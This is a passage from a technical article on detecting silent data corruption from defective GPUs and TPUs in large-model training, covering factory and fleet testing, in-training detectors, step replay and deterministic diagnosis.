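AEGIS does not check operations that work on one number at a time unless they are part of a recomputed chain. It also does not check parts of the model outside the main transformer layers. Within attention, the final multiplications that produce the gradients of queries and keys appear to be unprotected, because the *dV* check doesn't involve them and the GPU doesn't normally repeat them. Sampling can also miss errors, although a defective chip that keeps making them should eventually make one in a sampled operation.

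Lei and colleagues periodically replayed deterministic jobs across the cluster and investigated crashes and NaNs to look for corruption that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted data outside the main transformer layers. Taken at face value, one miss and 18 detections would mean that AEGIS catches about 95% of incidents.

The true figure could be much lower, because this search mostly finds errors that are frequent or harmful. On the faulty GPU that spoiled only one of 50 small training runs, 20 replays would all look normal with probability

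0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 67%

In another test, AEGIS caught all eight available defective machines, with ten training runs on each, although no single type of check caught all eight. But these machines were available because someone had already noticed that they corrupted data, so the test provides little evidence about defects that nobody has noticed.

*OpGuard* describes another ByteDance system, which takes fingerprints throughout two runs of the same job and finds the first operation where the fingerprints differ. The system has diagnosed over twenty problems in production. Some of these are a reason for caution, because they involved silent corruption that existing checks had missed.

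Checksums are least sensitive to small errors. An operator may not need to catch all of these, such as the fraction flips that did no noticeable harm in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. But an error with a small immediate effect can still do lasting damage, and a chip that makes only small errors could stay in the cluster for months, until a new workload or further wear makes its errors larger.

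## Testing chips before and between jobs

Some defective chips make errors that are too rare or too small for the checks inside a training run to catch, so operators and manufacturers also test chips separately, on calculations with known answers. They can run these tests in the factory, during burn-in, when a cluster opens, at intervals during service and between jobs. Later stages usually allow more time for testing, but a defect found later has had more chances to cause harm.

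### Scan tests in the factory

Factory tests largely check a chip's circuits directly, without running a program. The logic in a processor sits between flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit from one clock tick to the next. In test mode the flip-flops link up into long chains, and the tester uses them as follows:

1. It shifts a pattern of bits into the chains.
2. It lets the chip run normally for a tick or two, so that the logic computes with those bits.
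3. It shifts the results out and compares them with the correct ones.

Engineers call this a scan test. Suppose the output of an AND gate, which should be 1 only when both inputs are 1, is stuck at 0. A working gate also outputs 0 for the other three input combinations, so the pattern must set both inputs to 1 to expose the fault. Software works out such patterns for the whole chip and reports their coverage, the share of modelled faults they would expose.

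Slow gates are harder to catch because the test has to make the gate's output change and then check, at full clock speed, that the change arrives in time. A Siemens engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* that the change must also travel along a long path, because a short one has enough slack to hide a small delay.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that few defective chips escape, since real defects often behave differently from modelled faults. Mitra and colleagues call the stuck-at model grossly inaccurate. They cite an estimate that, for defects that don't depend on timing, over 90% of detections are lucky, meaning the fault model can't explain why the test pattern caught the chip. Newer models account for the slack on each path or the wiring inside each gate. One that Mitra and colleagues consider promising could need 10 to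 100 times as many patterns.

Whether a test exposes a defect also depends on the chip's supply voltage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* reports that Intel engineers found more defective chips by lowering the voltage by as little as 10 millivolts. Sandeep Bhatia, who leads test design for Google's TPUs, describes measuring the supply voltage on a defective chip that had passed earlier tests. The voltage swung up and down as the chip ran ordinary programs, and a marginal defect might cause an error only at the extremes. Manufacturers therefore add functional tests, which are programs with known outputs. These create realistic electrical noise, but they are expensive to write and nobody knows what share of defects they catch.

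Factories also have little time to test each chip, and according to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often regard more than several minutes as impractical. Meanwhile, the number of transistors per chip keeps growing. Nvidia gives 208 billion for its Blackwell GPU and 336 billion for its successor, Rubin.

Google's records suggest that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed or that developed early in service, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 of Google's computing platforms, that rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations did not have clearly lower rates.

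Manufacturers would improve their tests faster if they knew what they had missed. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back for analysis, choosing those that look most instructive:

| Result of the manufacturer's analysis | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| Could not reproduce a fault | 36% |
| Failed a test that the chip had once passed | 29% |
| Found a gap in the tests and closed it | 18% |
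| Found a gap but had no successful test for it yet | 10% |
| Chip damaged on the way | 7% |

Only the third row, fewer than one chip in five, led to a better factory test.

### Self-tests in cars and data centres

Built-in self-test puts the tester on the chip. In the usual version for logic, one circuit generates pseudo-random patterns for the scan chains, and another condenses the results into a short signature to compare with the correct one. A car's safety computer can run such a test at start-up, which is a good time to find latent faults, such as a broken lockstep comparator, before the car moves. Testing during a journey is more awkward because a scan test overwrites the flip-flops, so the computer must first stop using the part under test and save anything it needs from it.

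Start-up tests are less useful for an accelerator that may run for months without a restart, and they are often too shallow. An executive at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a power-on test is "some kind of sanity check", and that coverage of 80% or 90% is not enough for an operator worried about silent corruption. He said that data centres increasingly run the full set of factory test patterns in the field, daily, weekly or monthly.

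Mitra and colleagues favour stored test patterns over pseudo-random ones, which take a long time, have low coverage and can't be changed once the chip is made. In a scheme called CASP, the computer keeps thorough test patterns in flash memory outside the chip, and engineers can update them as they learn about new defects. The scheme adds about 1% to the chip's area and 1% to its power use, and reduces speed by 3% when tests run alongside normal work.

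Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have all built systems for this kind of testing. *Deterministic In-Fleet Scan Test for a Cloud Computing Platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large chip at Amazon Web Services that uses the same circuits for factory tests and tests in service. An Nvidia patent, *In system test of chips in functional systems*, covers field tests of logic and memory for a complete system on a chip, or for a separate GPU paired with one. Siemens' *Broadcom* presents a similar method for Broadcom's AI chips.

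*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-test engine inside the matrix unit of Ironwood, the TPU Google introduced in 2025. The engine runs functional patterns instead of scan patterns. Google uses it in the factory to catch defective chips that have passed structural tests, again during burn-in at the data centre, and later to find chips that have become defective in service.

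Nvidia says its newest racks can run GPU diagnostics without going offline, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. If so, operators could test more often, though the number of defects they find will still depend on the tests.

### Burn-in and acceptance

Burn-in runs new hardware hard, often at high temperature, so that weak parts fail before they reach customers. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes how engineers check GPU servers that are new or back from repair. They test the power supply, cooling and network links as well as the GPUs, run an extended burn-in, and certify the server before a customer can use it.

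Many acceptance tests check mainly for parts that are broken, slow or badly connected. Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics*, the guide to the company's standard data-centre checks, lists tests of memory, links, computing units, power and heat. It warns that these tests are not comprehensive hardware diagnostics and refers users to a separate field-diagnosis tool.

A few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines on one of Google's high-volume server platforms. The other 88% came to light in service:

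| How Google found the machine | Share | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests in service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious signals | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks in users' own software | 10% | 393 |

These figures cover every kind of defective chip, including those that crash, which probably raises the number in the third row. But each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed, so the tests had the first chance to catch every machine counted.

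### Testing a fleet in service

Meta has published the most detail about periodic testing, mainly from ordinary processors. Its Fleetscanner program tests servers that are already out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. In Meta's 2022 results, a server was tested this way about once every 180 days. The program had run 68 million tests in 4 billion seconds of machine time, or just under a minute per test.

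A second program, Ripple, runs tests lasting a few hundred milliseconds alongside customers' work. It ran about 2.5 billion tests a month, each with different starting values, and engineers could switch it off for sensitive workloads.

Both programs could detect 70% of the defective CPUs that either one found. Ripple needed about 15 days to find these, and Fleetscanner about six months. Only Fleetscanner's longer tests caught another 23%, and only Ripple's many repetitions caught the remaining 7%.

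The two programs together probably missed far more than 2% of defective CPUs, which is roughly the share this overlap would imply if they missed defects independently. Independence is unlikely, because a defect that is hard to trigger is hard for either program to find. Meta has since introduced a third method, Hardware Sentinel, which runs no tests and instead looks for software exceptions that cluster on one processor core. Meta says that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%, which also suggests that the tests had been missing more than 2%.

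Google uses a similar rule for CPUs. It suspects a core if, within 30 days, the core accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with at least five crashes across three or more functions. A software bug would tend to crash the same function repeatedly on any core. Further tests confirmed silent data corruption in over 70% of the suspect cores, and under 10% were false alarms.

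This approach has worked much less well on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel to defective GPUs at ByteDance, it found 17.5% of them, and the corruption had already happened by the time anything abnormal appeared in the logs.

By 2025 Meta had shortened Fleetscanner's cycle to between 45 and 60 days. Suppose a chip becomes defective at a random moment, tests come every *T* days, and each has a probability *c* of catching the defect. The chip then stays in service for an average of

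*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2)

days. With a perfect test, the average is 90 days on the old cycle and about 26 on the new one. If each test has only an even chance of success, the new cycle's average rises to 79 days. A better test and a shorter interval can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point.

A cluster that trains one large model has few natural breaks for maintenance, so operators also test machines between jobs. *Gemini* (2023) reports that while training the first Gemini models, Google ran scanners for silent corruption on idle TPU machines and kept spare machines ready to take over. Meta runs a few training steps of a model known to work and looks for NaNs or unexpected gradients. This can reveal a chip that gives wrong results regardless of the data, but it checks only one set of values.

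Ironwood can test itself even during a job. Its vector unit, which handles calculations other than matrix multiplication, performs the same operation in many parallel lanes. When an instruction leaves some circuits idle, the chip repeats a random sample of the odd lanes' work on the even lanes and compares the results. Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed. Because the repeat uses different circuits, it can expose a defect that produces the same wrong answer every time. In Google's fleet, this test has consistently found defective chips that had passed every other screen.

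### How much offline tests miss

Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of offline test on GPUs that they had already confirmed as defective:

| Test | What it does | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tools | Runs diagnostics for the GPU | 30% |
| GPU-Burn | Repeats large matrix multiplications | 20% |
| PEPPA-X | Searches for inputs that make a program especially vulnerable to errors | 37.5% |

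The percentages would fit 12, 8 and 15 of the 40 defective GPUs that the company had identified by then. GPU-Burn's low score is consistent with the team's detailed study of 23 GPUs, of which only about 17% had first gone wrong in matrix multiplication. Offline stress tests that used production workloads did better, finding 10 of those 23 GPUs.

Lei and colleagues got a similar result from the GPU maker's diagnostics, which took hours to run and found two of eight faulty machines. One of the two had a matrix-multiplication fault that all four kinds of AEGIS check also caught. But an earlier study of another training system, ByteRobust, reported that such diagnostics find about 70% of faulty GPUs. At that rate, they would find two or fewer of eight faulty machines only about 1% of the time.

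Selection probably explains the difference, because all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they joined the cluster. Suppose 100 defective GPUs arrive and the first round of diagnostics catches 70. Most of the remaining 30 have the faults that are hardest to trigger, and the tests missed the others by chance. If a second round finds a quarter of these 30, it catches 7 or 8 more, for a total of about 78. Both figures can therefore be right, since the 70% applies to unscreened GPUs and the 25% to GPUs already in service.

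The same selection probably lowers the percentages in the table. But the sample can't include defective GPUs that no method has found, which biases the percentages upward.

### How long a test would have to run

If a defect appears with a small probability *p* in each run of a test, catching it with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* runs. The chance of missing it in all *k* runs is about *e*<sup>−*kp*</sup>, which is about 0.05 when *k* = 3/*p*.

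ByteDance's defective GPUs covered the whole range in this table, which assumes that each run takes one minute:

| Chance of an error per run | Runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 21 days |
| 0.000001% | 300 million | 570 years |

No operator will hold back a new cluster for 21 days to catch a defect of the middle kind, and even that wait would not catch the last kind. Zheng and colleagues conclude that passing a stress test of fixed length is not a reliable reason to accept a GPU.

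At Google, Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective. The median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,100 hours. This is within a factor of two of the 514,000 that ByteDance's incident rate implies if one GPU in 1,000 is defective. At the median rate, a test would have to run for about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A two-day test would have a 4% chance. Defective CPUs erred at a similar rate even when they ran only tests. Some chips err far more often than the median, which helps explain how a few days of testing could still find 12% of Google's defective machines.

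Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that the test can trigger the defect at all. Many defects appear only with certain operations, number formats or input values, and ByteDance's error rates come from replays of the very workloads that had exposed each fault. If a test has a probability *a* of including anything that triggers a given defect, its chance of finding the defect after *k* runs is

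*a* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

This never rises above *a*, however long the test runs. If *a* is 40%, a year of testing misses at least 60% of defects. Only different tests can raise the limit, so it helps to vary the inputs, as Ripple does, and to test at several voltages. Temperature is harder to vary once a chip is in a server.

The tests that Mitra and colleagues ran sometimes seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, but further tests then revealed many more. The falling count meant only that the existing tests had found nearly all the defective chips they could detect.

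### What a passed test is worth

Short tests are still useful because they remove the chips that err most often. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly catch a chip that is wrong 1% of the time, if the test can trigger the defect. It has only about a 10% chance of catching a chip that is wrong 0.01% of the time. But that chip does damage much less often, and the checks inside the training run have time to find it.

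Short tests also take little time. Ten minutes of testing before a month-long job adds 0.02% to the total time. If a bad chip would set the job back a day, the test saves time on average if it has a better than 0.7% chance of preventing that loss.

A passed test says little about a GPU that is already under suspicion. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a particular GPU ruined a run, and they test it with tools that find 30% of defective GPUs. If it passes, the probability that it is defective falls only from 50% to

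(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

Few operators would knowingly put a chip with those odds back into a 10,000-GPU job. For a new GPU with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being defective, the same result lowers that chance to 0.7 in 1,000. That is low enough to start work, though the largest jobs will still include defective chips.

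## Watching a training run for signs of corruption

Screening can't keep every defective chip out of a large job, so operators also watch the training run itself. The training software already records several signals that corruption can disturb, and checking them adds almost no overhead. However, causes unrelated to hardware disturb each of these signals more often than corruption does.

| Signal | Possible sign of corruption | More common causes |
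|---|---|---|
| Loss | Sudden jump or unexpectedly slow progress | Unusual text, learning rate too high |
| Gradient norm (the length of the gradient) | Sudden jump | The same |
| NaN or infinity | Any occurrence | Overflow in a short number format, a bug |
| Optimizer state (running averages of past gradients) | Values far outside the usual range | Unstable training |
| Crash | Error that comes and goes | A bug, a network failure |

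### Crashes that look like bugs

The ByteDance job that stopped with a message about mismatched array sizes was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to one of several smaller networks called experts. The program counts how many tokens each expert will receive, marks which token goes where, and later splits the data according to those counts.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the failure with four tokens and two experts, each of which should receive two tokens. If a faulty GPU loses one of the marks, only three tokens reach a line of code that expects four, and the program stops there rather than at the operation that went wrong.

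Training exposed 13 of the 23 defective GPUs in the ByteDance study, through NaNs, crashes, error messages or poor convergence. The most useful clue is often that the failure doesn't recur when engineers rerun the same data, though some software bugs are also intermittent.

### How much the usual signals catch

Some corruption is easy to see in a training run's metrics. Lei and colleagues describe a job on about 10,000 GPUs in which the loss and gradient norm both spiked, then behaved normally after engineers removed one GPU and resumed training. But most incidents in their deployment caused no such spikes.

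Zheng and colleagues measured how many of ByteDance's known defective GPUs each signal would have revealed, then repeated the test with injected faults:

| Signal | Defective GPUs caught | Injected faults caught | Average delay for injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (with gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps |
| Gradient norm | 25% (with loss) | 17% | 109 steps |
| Bounds on optimizer state | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |

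As with the offline tests, GPUs with undetected defects are missing from the sample, so the figures for real GPUs are probably too high. A defective GPU may also err many times, which gives each signal more than one chance to reveal it.

Detection delay matters almost as much as coverage. If a job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the loss changes only 127 steps after the corruption, at least one checkpoint will contain the damage.

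Errors are hard to detect from the training loss. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from an undisturbed run's, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In another test, moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. A threshold low enough to catch the faulty GPU would also flag ordinary changes in the set-up.

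### What the optimizer remembers

The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most language models use Adam or its close relative AdamW, which keep two running averages for every parameter. With *g* as the latest gradient,

*m* ← *β*<sub>1</sub>*m* + (1 − *β*<sub>1</sub>)*g*

*v* ← *β*<sub>2</sub>*v* + (1 − *β*<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sup>2</sup>

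The parameter then changes by about *ηm*/√*v*, where *η* is the learning rate. Dividing by √*v* keeps the changes similar in size whether gradients are large or small.

This division also hides corruption. Suppose a fault makes one gradient *g* a billion times too large, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *β*<sub>2</sub> is 0.999. Then *m* jumps to about 0.1*g* and √*v* to about 0.032*g*, so the parameter moves by only 3.2*η*, however large *g* is. Over the next few dozen steps it keeps moving the wrong way, by about 32*η* in all. After that it hardly moves, because *m* shrinks by 10% a step and √*v* by only 0.05%. √*v* would take more than 30,000 steps to return to normal.

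Yi He's *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes this kind of damage in a study of more than 2.9 million training runs with injected faults. The study translated single bit flips in the circuits of NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia accelerator, into software errors and injected them on Google's TPUs. Most of the models were image classifiers. Between 82% and 90% of the faults, depending on the model, had no significant effect on the result. Some of the others caused accuracy to fall over 10 to 100 steps and then stay low. When such a fault occurred in the backward pass, the loss looked normal throughout.

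A fault that does lasting harm must change data that later training steps use. Yi He found that every such fault produced an abnormally large value within two steps, either in the optimizer's gradient history or in the running average of input variance that some normalisation layers keep. A check therefore only needs to compare these stored values with a limit.

The limit for gradient history comes from the arithmetic of training:

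1. The model's last layer produces probabilities between 0 and 1, and the correct answers are also 0 or 1. With a batch of *b* examples, the gradient at each output therefore lies between −1/*b* and 1/*b*.
2. If the layers keep numbers at roughly the same scale, the same range applies throughout the network.
3. The gradient of a weight is a sum of *n* such values, each multiplied by an input with a variance of about 1. Its standard deviation is then at most √*n*/*b*.
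4. The limit is 20 standard deviations, or 20√*n*/*b*.

If gradients followed a normal distribution, a healthy chip would exceed this limit with a probability below 3 × 10<sup>−89</sup>. Real gradients have more outliers than that, so nobody should take the figure literally. But the gap between the limits and the harmful values was enormous:

| Stored value | Limits for the models tested | Values in runs that went wrong |
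|---|---|---|
| Gradient history | 21 to 85 | 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Running variance | 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3.0 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

When a value exceeds its limit, the program repeats the last two steps. The check slowed training by at most 0.025% on average and took 24 to 32 lines of code.

ByteDance's lower detection rates are consistent with these results, because Zheng and colleagues counted all faults, while the limits are meant to catch only those likely to do lasting harm. The method may also suit language models less well. Many use a form of normalisation that keeps no running variance, and their training commonly involves clipping gradients, or scaling the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a maximum, often 1. A gradient clipped to a norm of 1 could not push the history past a limit of 21,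 so an operator would have to check gradients before clipping or calculate a tighter limit.

Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training vary widely and can reach extreme values on healthy hardware. They also point out that the check raises an alarm for harmless deviations. Yi He accepts the second point but still considers an alarm useful, because a value so far out of range probably means the chip needs investigating. This is a good reason to inspect the chip but a weaker reason to interrupt a 10,000-GPU job.

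### Catching harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues designed their own detector after observing how flipped bits in matrix multiplications affected training. The gradient norm was normally about 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10<sup>19</sup>, and sometimes to infinity. Faults in the forward pass did not change the norm, but some raised attention scores as high as 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Since these scores normally change smoothly from step to step, a sudden jump in the largest one is another strong sign of corruption.

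Clipping limited the damage from most large gradients. Without it, one corrupted gradient made *v* infinite, and the parameters concerned stopped changing altogether. But clipping has a weakness of its own. It multiplies the gradient by

maximum norm / actual norm

If the actual norm is infinite, this factor is zero, so the step's work on every GPU is lost and the optimizer updates the parameters from its running averages alone. The clipped norm is then zero, which should stand out. A large but finite spike doesn't stand out in the clipped norm, because clipping reduces the norm to the allowed maximum, so it is important to record the norm before clipping too.

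The detector concentrates on *R*, the typical size of the parameter changes in whichever group of parameters changed most. After an injected fault, *R* jumped at once, while the loss rose gradually afterwards. The detector raises an alarm if

|*R<sub>t</sub>* − *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>| > *μ* / (*α*√Δ*G*)

where *μ* is the average change in *R* early in training, Δ*G* is the rise in the gradient norm since the last step, and *α* sets the sensitivity. With the recommended *α* of 0.05, a rise of 1 in the gradient norm means that *R* must change by 20 times the usual amount to raise an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. A norm of infinity or NaN always raises an alarm.

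After an alarm, the program recomputes the step. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this on three models for 10,000 steps each, with a fault about once every 100 steps:

| Model size | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1% or less and caused no false alarms in healthy runs. Without it, the models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps' worth of training behind a healthy run, a loss of 30 to 40 steps for each of the roughly 100 faults.

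The test favoured the detector in two ways. The injected faults were the kinds that had done the most harm in earlier experiments, so they caused large changes in *R*. The researchers also switched off fault injection during recomputation, whereas a defective GPU might go wrong again. Each model trained on a single GPU, so it is uncertain how well the method works when thousands of GPUs combine their gradients. If each GPU ran the check on its own gradients before combining them, the alarm would also identify the faulty GPU.

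### Faults that fade and faults that last

*TrainSDC*, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, compares how much lasting damage faults do in different parts of a model. The researchers injected faults into each part of a transformer layer in two models of about 130 million parameters. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers on one GPU. They recorded the largest gap between the faulty run's loss and a healthy run's, as well as the gap at the end, about 800 to 950 steps after the starting point.

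| Where the fault struck | Immediate change in loss | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Values used in attention, feed-forward network, layer output | Large | Mostly faded |
| Queries and keys | Modest | Largest |
| Normalisation | Large | Also large |
| Gradients in the backward pass | Similar for most parts | Similar for most parts |

Errors in queries and keys are hard to see. A wrong score can direct attention to the wrong words, but the weights still sum to one, so the output is still an average of ordinary value vectors. The output is therefore wrong but normal in size, and the model learns from it. A corrupted value vector, by contrast, enters the output directly and makes it abnormally large.

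This is why *TrainSDC* calculates queries and keys twice. It also uses two methods that need less computation, and the first covers the rest of the forward pass. Each layer adds its results to a stream of numbers that runs through the whole model, and the program measures how much each addition increases the size of that stream. All data-parallel groups have the same parameters, so the increase should be similar on every GPU even though the texts differ. If the increase on one GPU is far from the median of the others, the program discards the step's gradients and recomputes them.

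The second method protects gradients from large errors without detecting them. In bfloat16, flipping an exponent bit makes a number larger if the bit was 0 and smaller if it was 1. A gradient that is too small does little harm, so it's safer for the exponent bits to be 1.

Most gradients are tiny. A gradient of 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, has the exponent bits 01101011. If the fourth bit from the left flips, the gradient becomes 65,536 times too large. *TrainSDC* multiplies the loss by 2<sup>15</sup> before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor and changes these bits to 01111010. The same flip now makes the gradient 65,536 times too small. Before updating the parameters, the program divides the gradients by 2<sup>15</sup>. The scaling doesn't help with the first exponent bit, which is 0 in every number smaller than 2.

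The main test used a Llama model with about a billion parameters on six GPUs, with 813 faults over 814 steps. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. The table shows the change in final loss compared with a healthy run:

| Protection | Slowdown | 10 numbers per fault | 100,000 numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.0172 | Training failed |
| Check for NaN and infinity | About 0 | +0.0172 | +0.118 |
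| Check for loss spikes | About 0 | +0.0172 | +0.115 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% | +0.0175 | +0.107 |
| LLMFT, a trained fault detector | 13.5% | +0.0168 | +0.094 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% | +0.0108 | +0.0054 |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.65% | −0.00004 | +0.0006 |

The final losses of a smaller Qwen model followed much the same pattern. The usual alarms kept training going under severe faults but did not help with mild ones.

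The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the other methods, because teams seldom tune competing designs as carefully as their own. Altenbernd and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% for the detector that showed a 12.1% slowdown here, though on different models and hardware.

*TrainSDC* missed many faults, even though the final losses were excellent. On the Llama model, it detected 43% of forward-pass faults that corrupted 10 numbers and 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. For the Qwen model, the figures were 41% and 78%. It caught every fault in queries and keys. It most often missed faults in the attention weights and scores, where it missed large faults just as often as small ones. The backward-pass check in AEGIS covers attention weights, so the two methods might work well together.

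For small faults, scaling the gradients alone reduced the change in the Llama model's final loss to 0.0003. This helps the model but gives the operator no warning. If a persistent defect caused the errors, the chip would stay in service, and the signs that might have exposed the defect would be weaker.

The program raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps across both models. False alarms would probably be more frequent in a long training run on thousands of GPUs, because the program would compare many more GPUs at every step.

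### Errors in combining gradients

The methods above deal with errors inside one GPU's calculations. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* covers errors that arise while GPUs combine their gradients. Different GPUs may then receive different totals, and their copies of the model slowly drift apart without crashing the run. The paper's remedy, PAFT, periodically synchronises the copies.

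Only in this case does comparing the copies after a step reveal corruption. A short checksum of each copy's parameters is enough, because healthy copies should match in every bit. ByteDance found no silent corruption from communication in 35 million GPU-hours, but the check is still worth running because it adds little overhead.

### Google's replay of suspicious steps

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an approach that accepts many false alarms. Google trained the models on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over multiple data centres. Whenever a step's metrics looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated the step and compared checksums of intermediate results from each chip. On earlier large runs, finding a machine with silent corruption could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. With replay, the system usually identified a faulty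 chip within a few minutes of its first errors and removed it from the job.

The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. The share of all steps known to be corrupt was therefore

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

or about one in 6,700. In a run of a million steps, Google would replay 2,500 and find 150 corrupt ones. Duplicating everything would mean repeating all million steps, 400 times as many. Google's engineers repeated far more steps for other reasons, since replays and rollbacks to debug the model made up about 4.5% of all the steps computed.

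The metrics wrongly flagged only about one healthy step in 425, but corrupt steps are much rarer than that, so 94% of the alarms were false.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how long it takes to respond to each alarm. At Google, each real case took about 17 replays to find, so the scheme saves time if an undetected corrupt step would set training back by more than 17 steps. The faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected each set training back by 30 to 40 steps, though they lasted up to five steps and were chosen to be harmful. A replay can also lead to the removal of a defective chip, which prevents later errors. If the job instead went back 100 steps after every alarm, the same alarms would make the run 25% longer.

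Because replaying a step takes little compute, the alarm can also be more sensitive. If a missed error wastes 35 steps, replaying a step is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is corrupt exceeds one in 35, or about 3%. An operator whose alarms are nearly always right has probably set the threshold too high and is missing errors that a replay could have caught.

The most important of replay's three blind spots is corruption that leaves the metrics looking normal, because the system never repeats those steps. Google doesn't report how much corruption it missed this way. If its metrics caught only 17% of corrupt steps, the share of injected faults that the gradient norm caught at ByteDance, the true corruption rate would be about one step in 1,100.

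Replaying a step can also miss a fault whose symptoms are delayed. If a fault damages the parameters and the loss jumps 100 steps later, repeating the step where the loss jumped gives exactly the same result, because both runs start from the damaged parameters. The hardware then wrongly appears healthy.

A chip that makes the same mistake every time can also pass if it runs both the original step and the replay. Google doesn't say whether its replays move work to other chips.

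An operator could estimate how much corruption the metrics miss by also replaying some steps at random, preferably on other chips. Under the 17% assumption, replaying 2,500 random steps of a million-step run would find only about two corrupt steps with normal metrics, compared with 150 corrupt steps from replaying 2,500 suspicious ones. Two is too few for a precise estimate, but finding ten would be a clear warning that the metrics were missing most of the corruption.

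## Finding the faulty chip and resuming the run

By the time an alarm stops a training run, the faulty chip has usually passed its errors to thousands of others. Replaying the suspicious steps can identify the faulty chip, but only if healthy chips produce exactly the same bits every time. In most training jobs, they do so only if engineers make the job bitwise deterministic.

### Why healthy chips disagree

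Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A bitwise comparison would flag this difference even though neither result is a hardware error.

On a GPU, many threads may add numbers into the same memory cell using atomic operations, which guarantee that no addition is lost but don't fix the order of the additions. When Zheng and colleagues repeated one such operation on the same inputs, the results varied by up to about 0.003 around their mean. Software libraries can also change the order, because they often time several versions of a multiplication and pick the fastest, which may differ between runs.

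The network can also affect the order of addition. To add up gradients from four chips, a communication library can pass a running total around a ring, which computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, or combine pairs in a tree, which computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). Nvidia's library chooses according to the connections it detects, so a failed network card can change the order from one run to the next. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model over five network layouts, and within 100 steps the losses differed by several thousandths.

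Changing the number of chips alters the computation even more, because the training software then splits the model differently and merges different operations. Engineers therefore can't check a suspicious job just by rerunning it on a small cluster and comparing the two losses.

ByteDance's engineers dealt with each source of variation separately:

| What varies | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Order of atomic additions | Rewrite the operation so that additions happen in a fixed order |
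| Choice of multiplication program | Switch off automatic tuning and fix the choice |
| Route that gradients take through the network | Fix the algorithm and the number of channels, whatever the state of the network |
| Order in which tokens reach the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Fix the order |
| Random choices, such as the order of the training data | Record or regenerate the same random numbers |

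These settings stay on during normal training. If engineers switched them on only for a replay, the GPUs would run different programs from the ones that had exposed the fault, and the fault might not reappear.

Zheng and colleagues measured a less than 0.01% difference in step time, and the time spent on debugging fell by 70%. The small difference is a little surprising, since forcing threads to take turns normally slows them down. ByteDance wrote its own deterministic versions of several operations, and a team that relied on standard ones might see a larger slowdown. A fixed network configuration also prevents the library from adapting when a link slows down or fails.

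### Two halves of a cluster with the same text

SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built, uses this determinism to compare groups of GPUs. Each data-parallel group divides its copy of the model into pipeline stages, blocks of layers that run on separate GPUs and pass their results on to the next stage. After an alarm, the search goes as follows:

1. SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the groups into two halves with the same layout.
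2. Both halves train on the same text, so each group has a partner that should compute the same numbers.
3. Whenever a stage passes on its results, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data.
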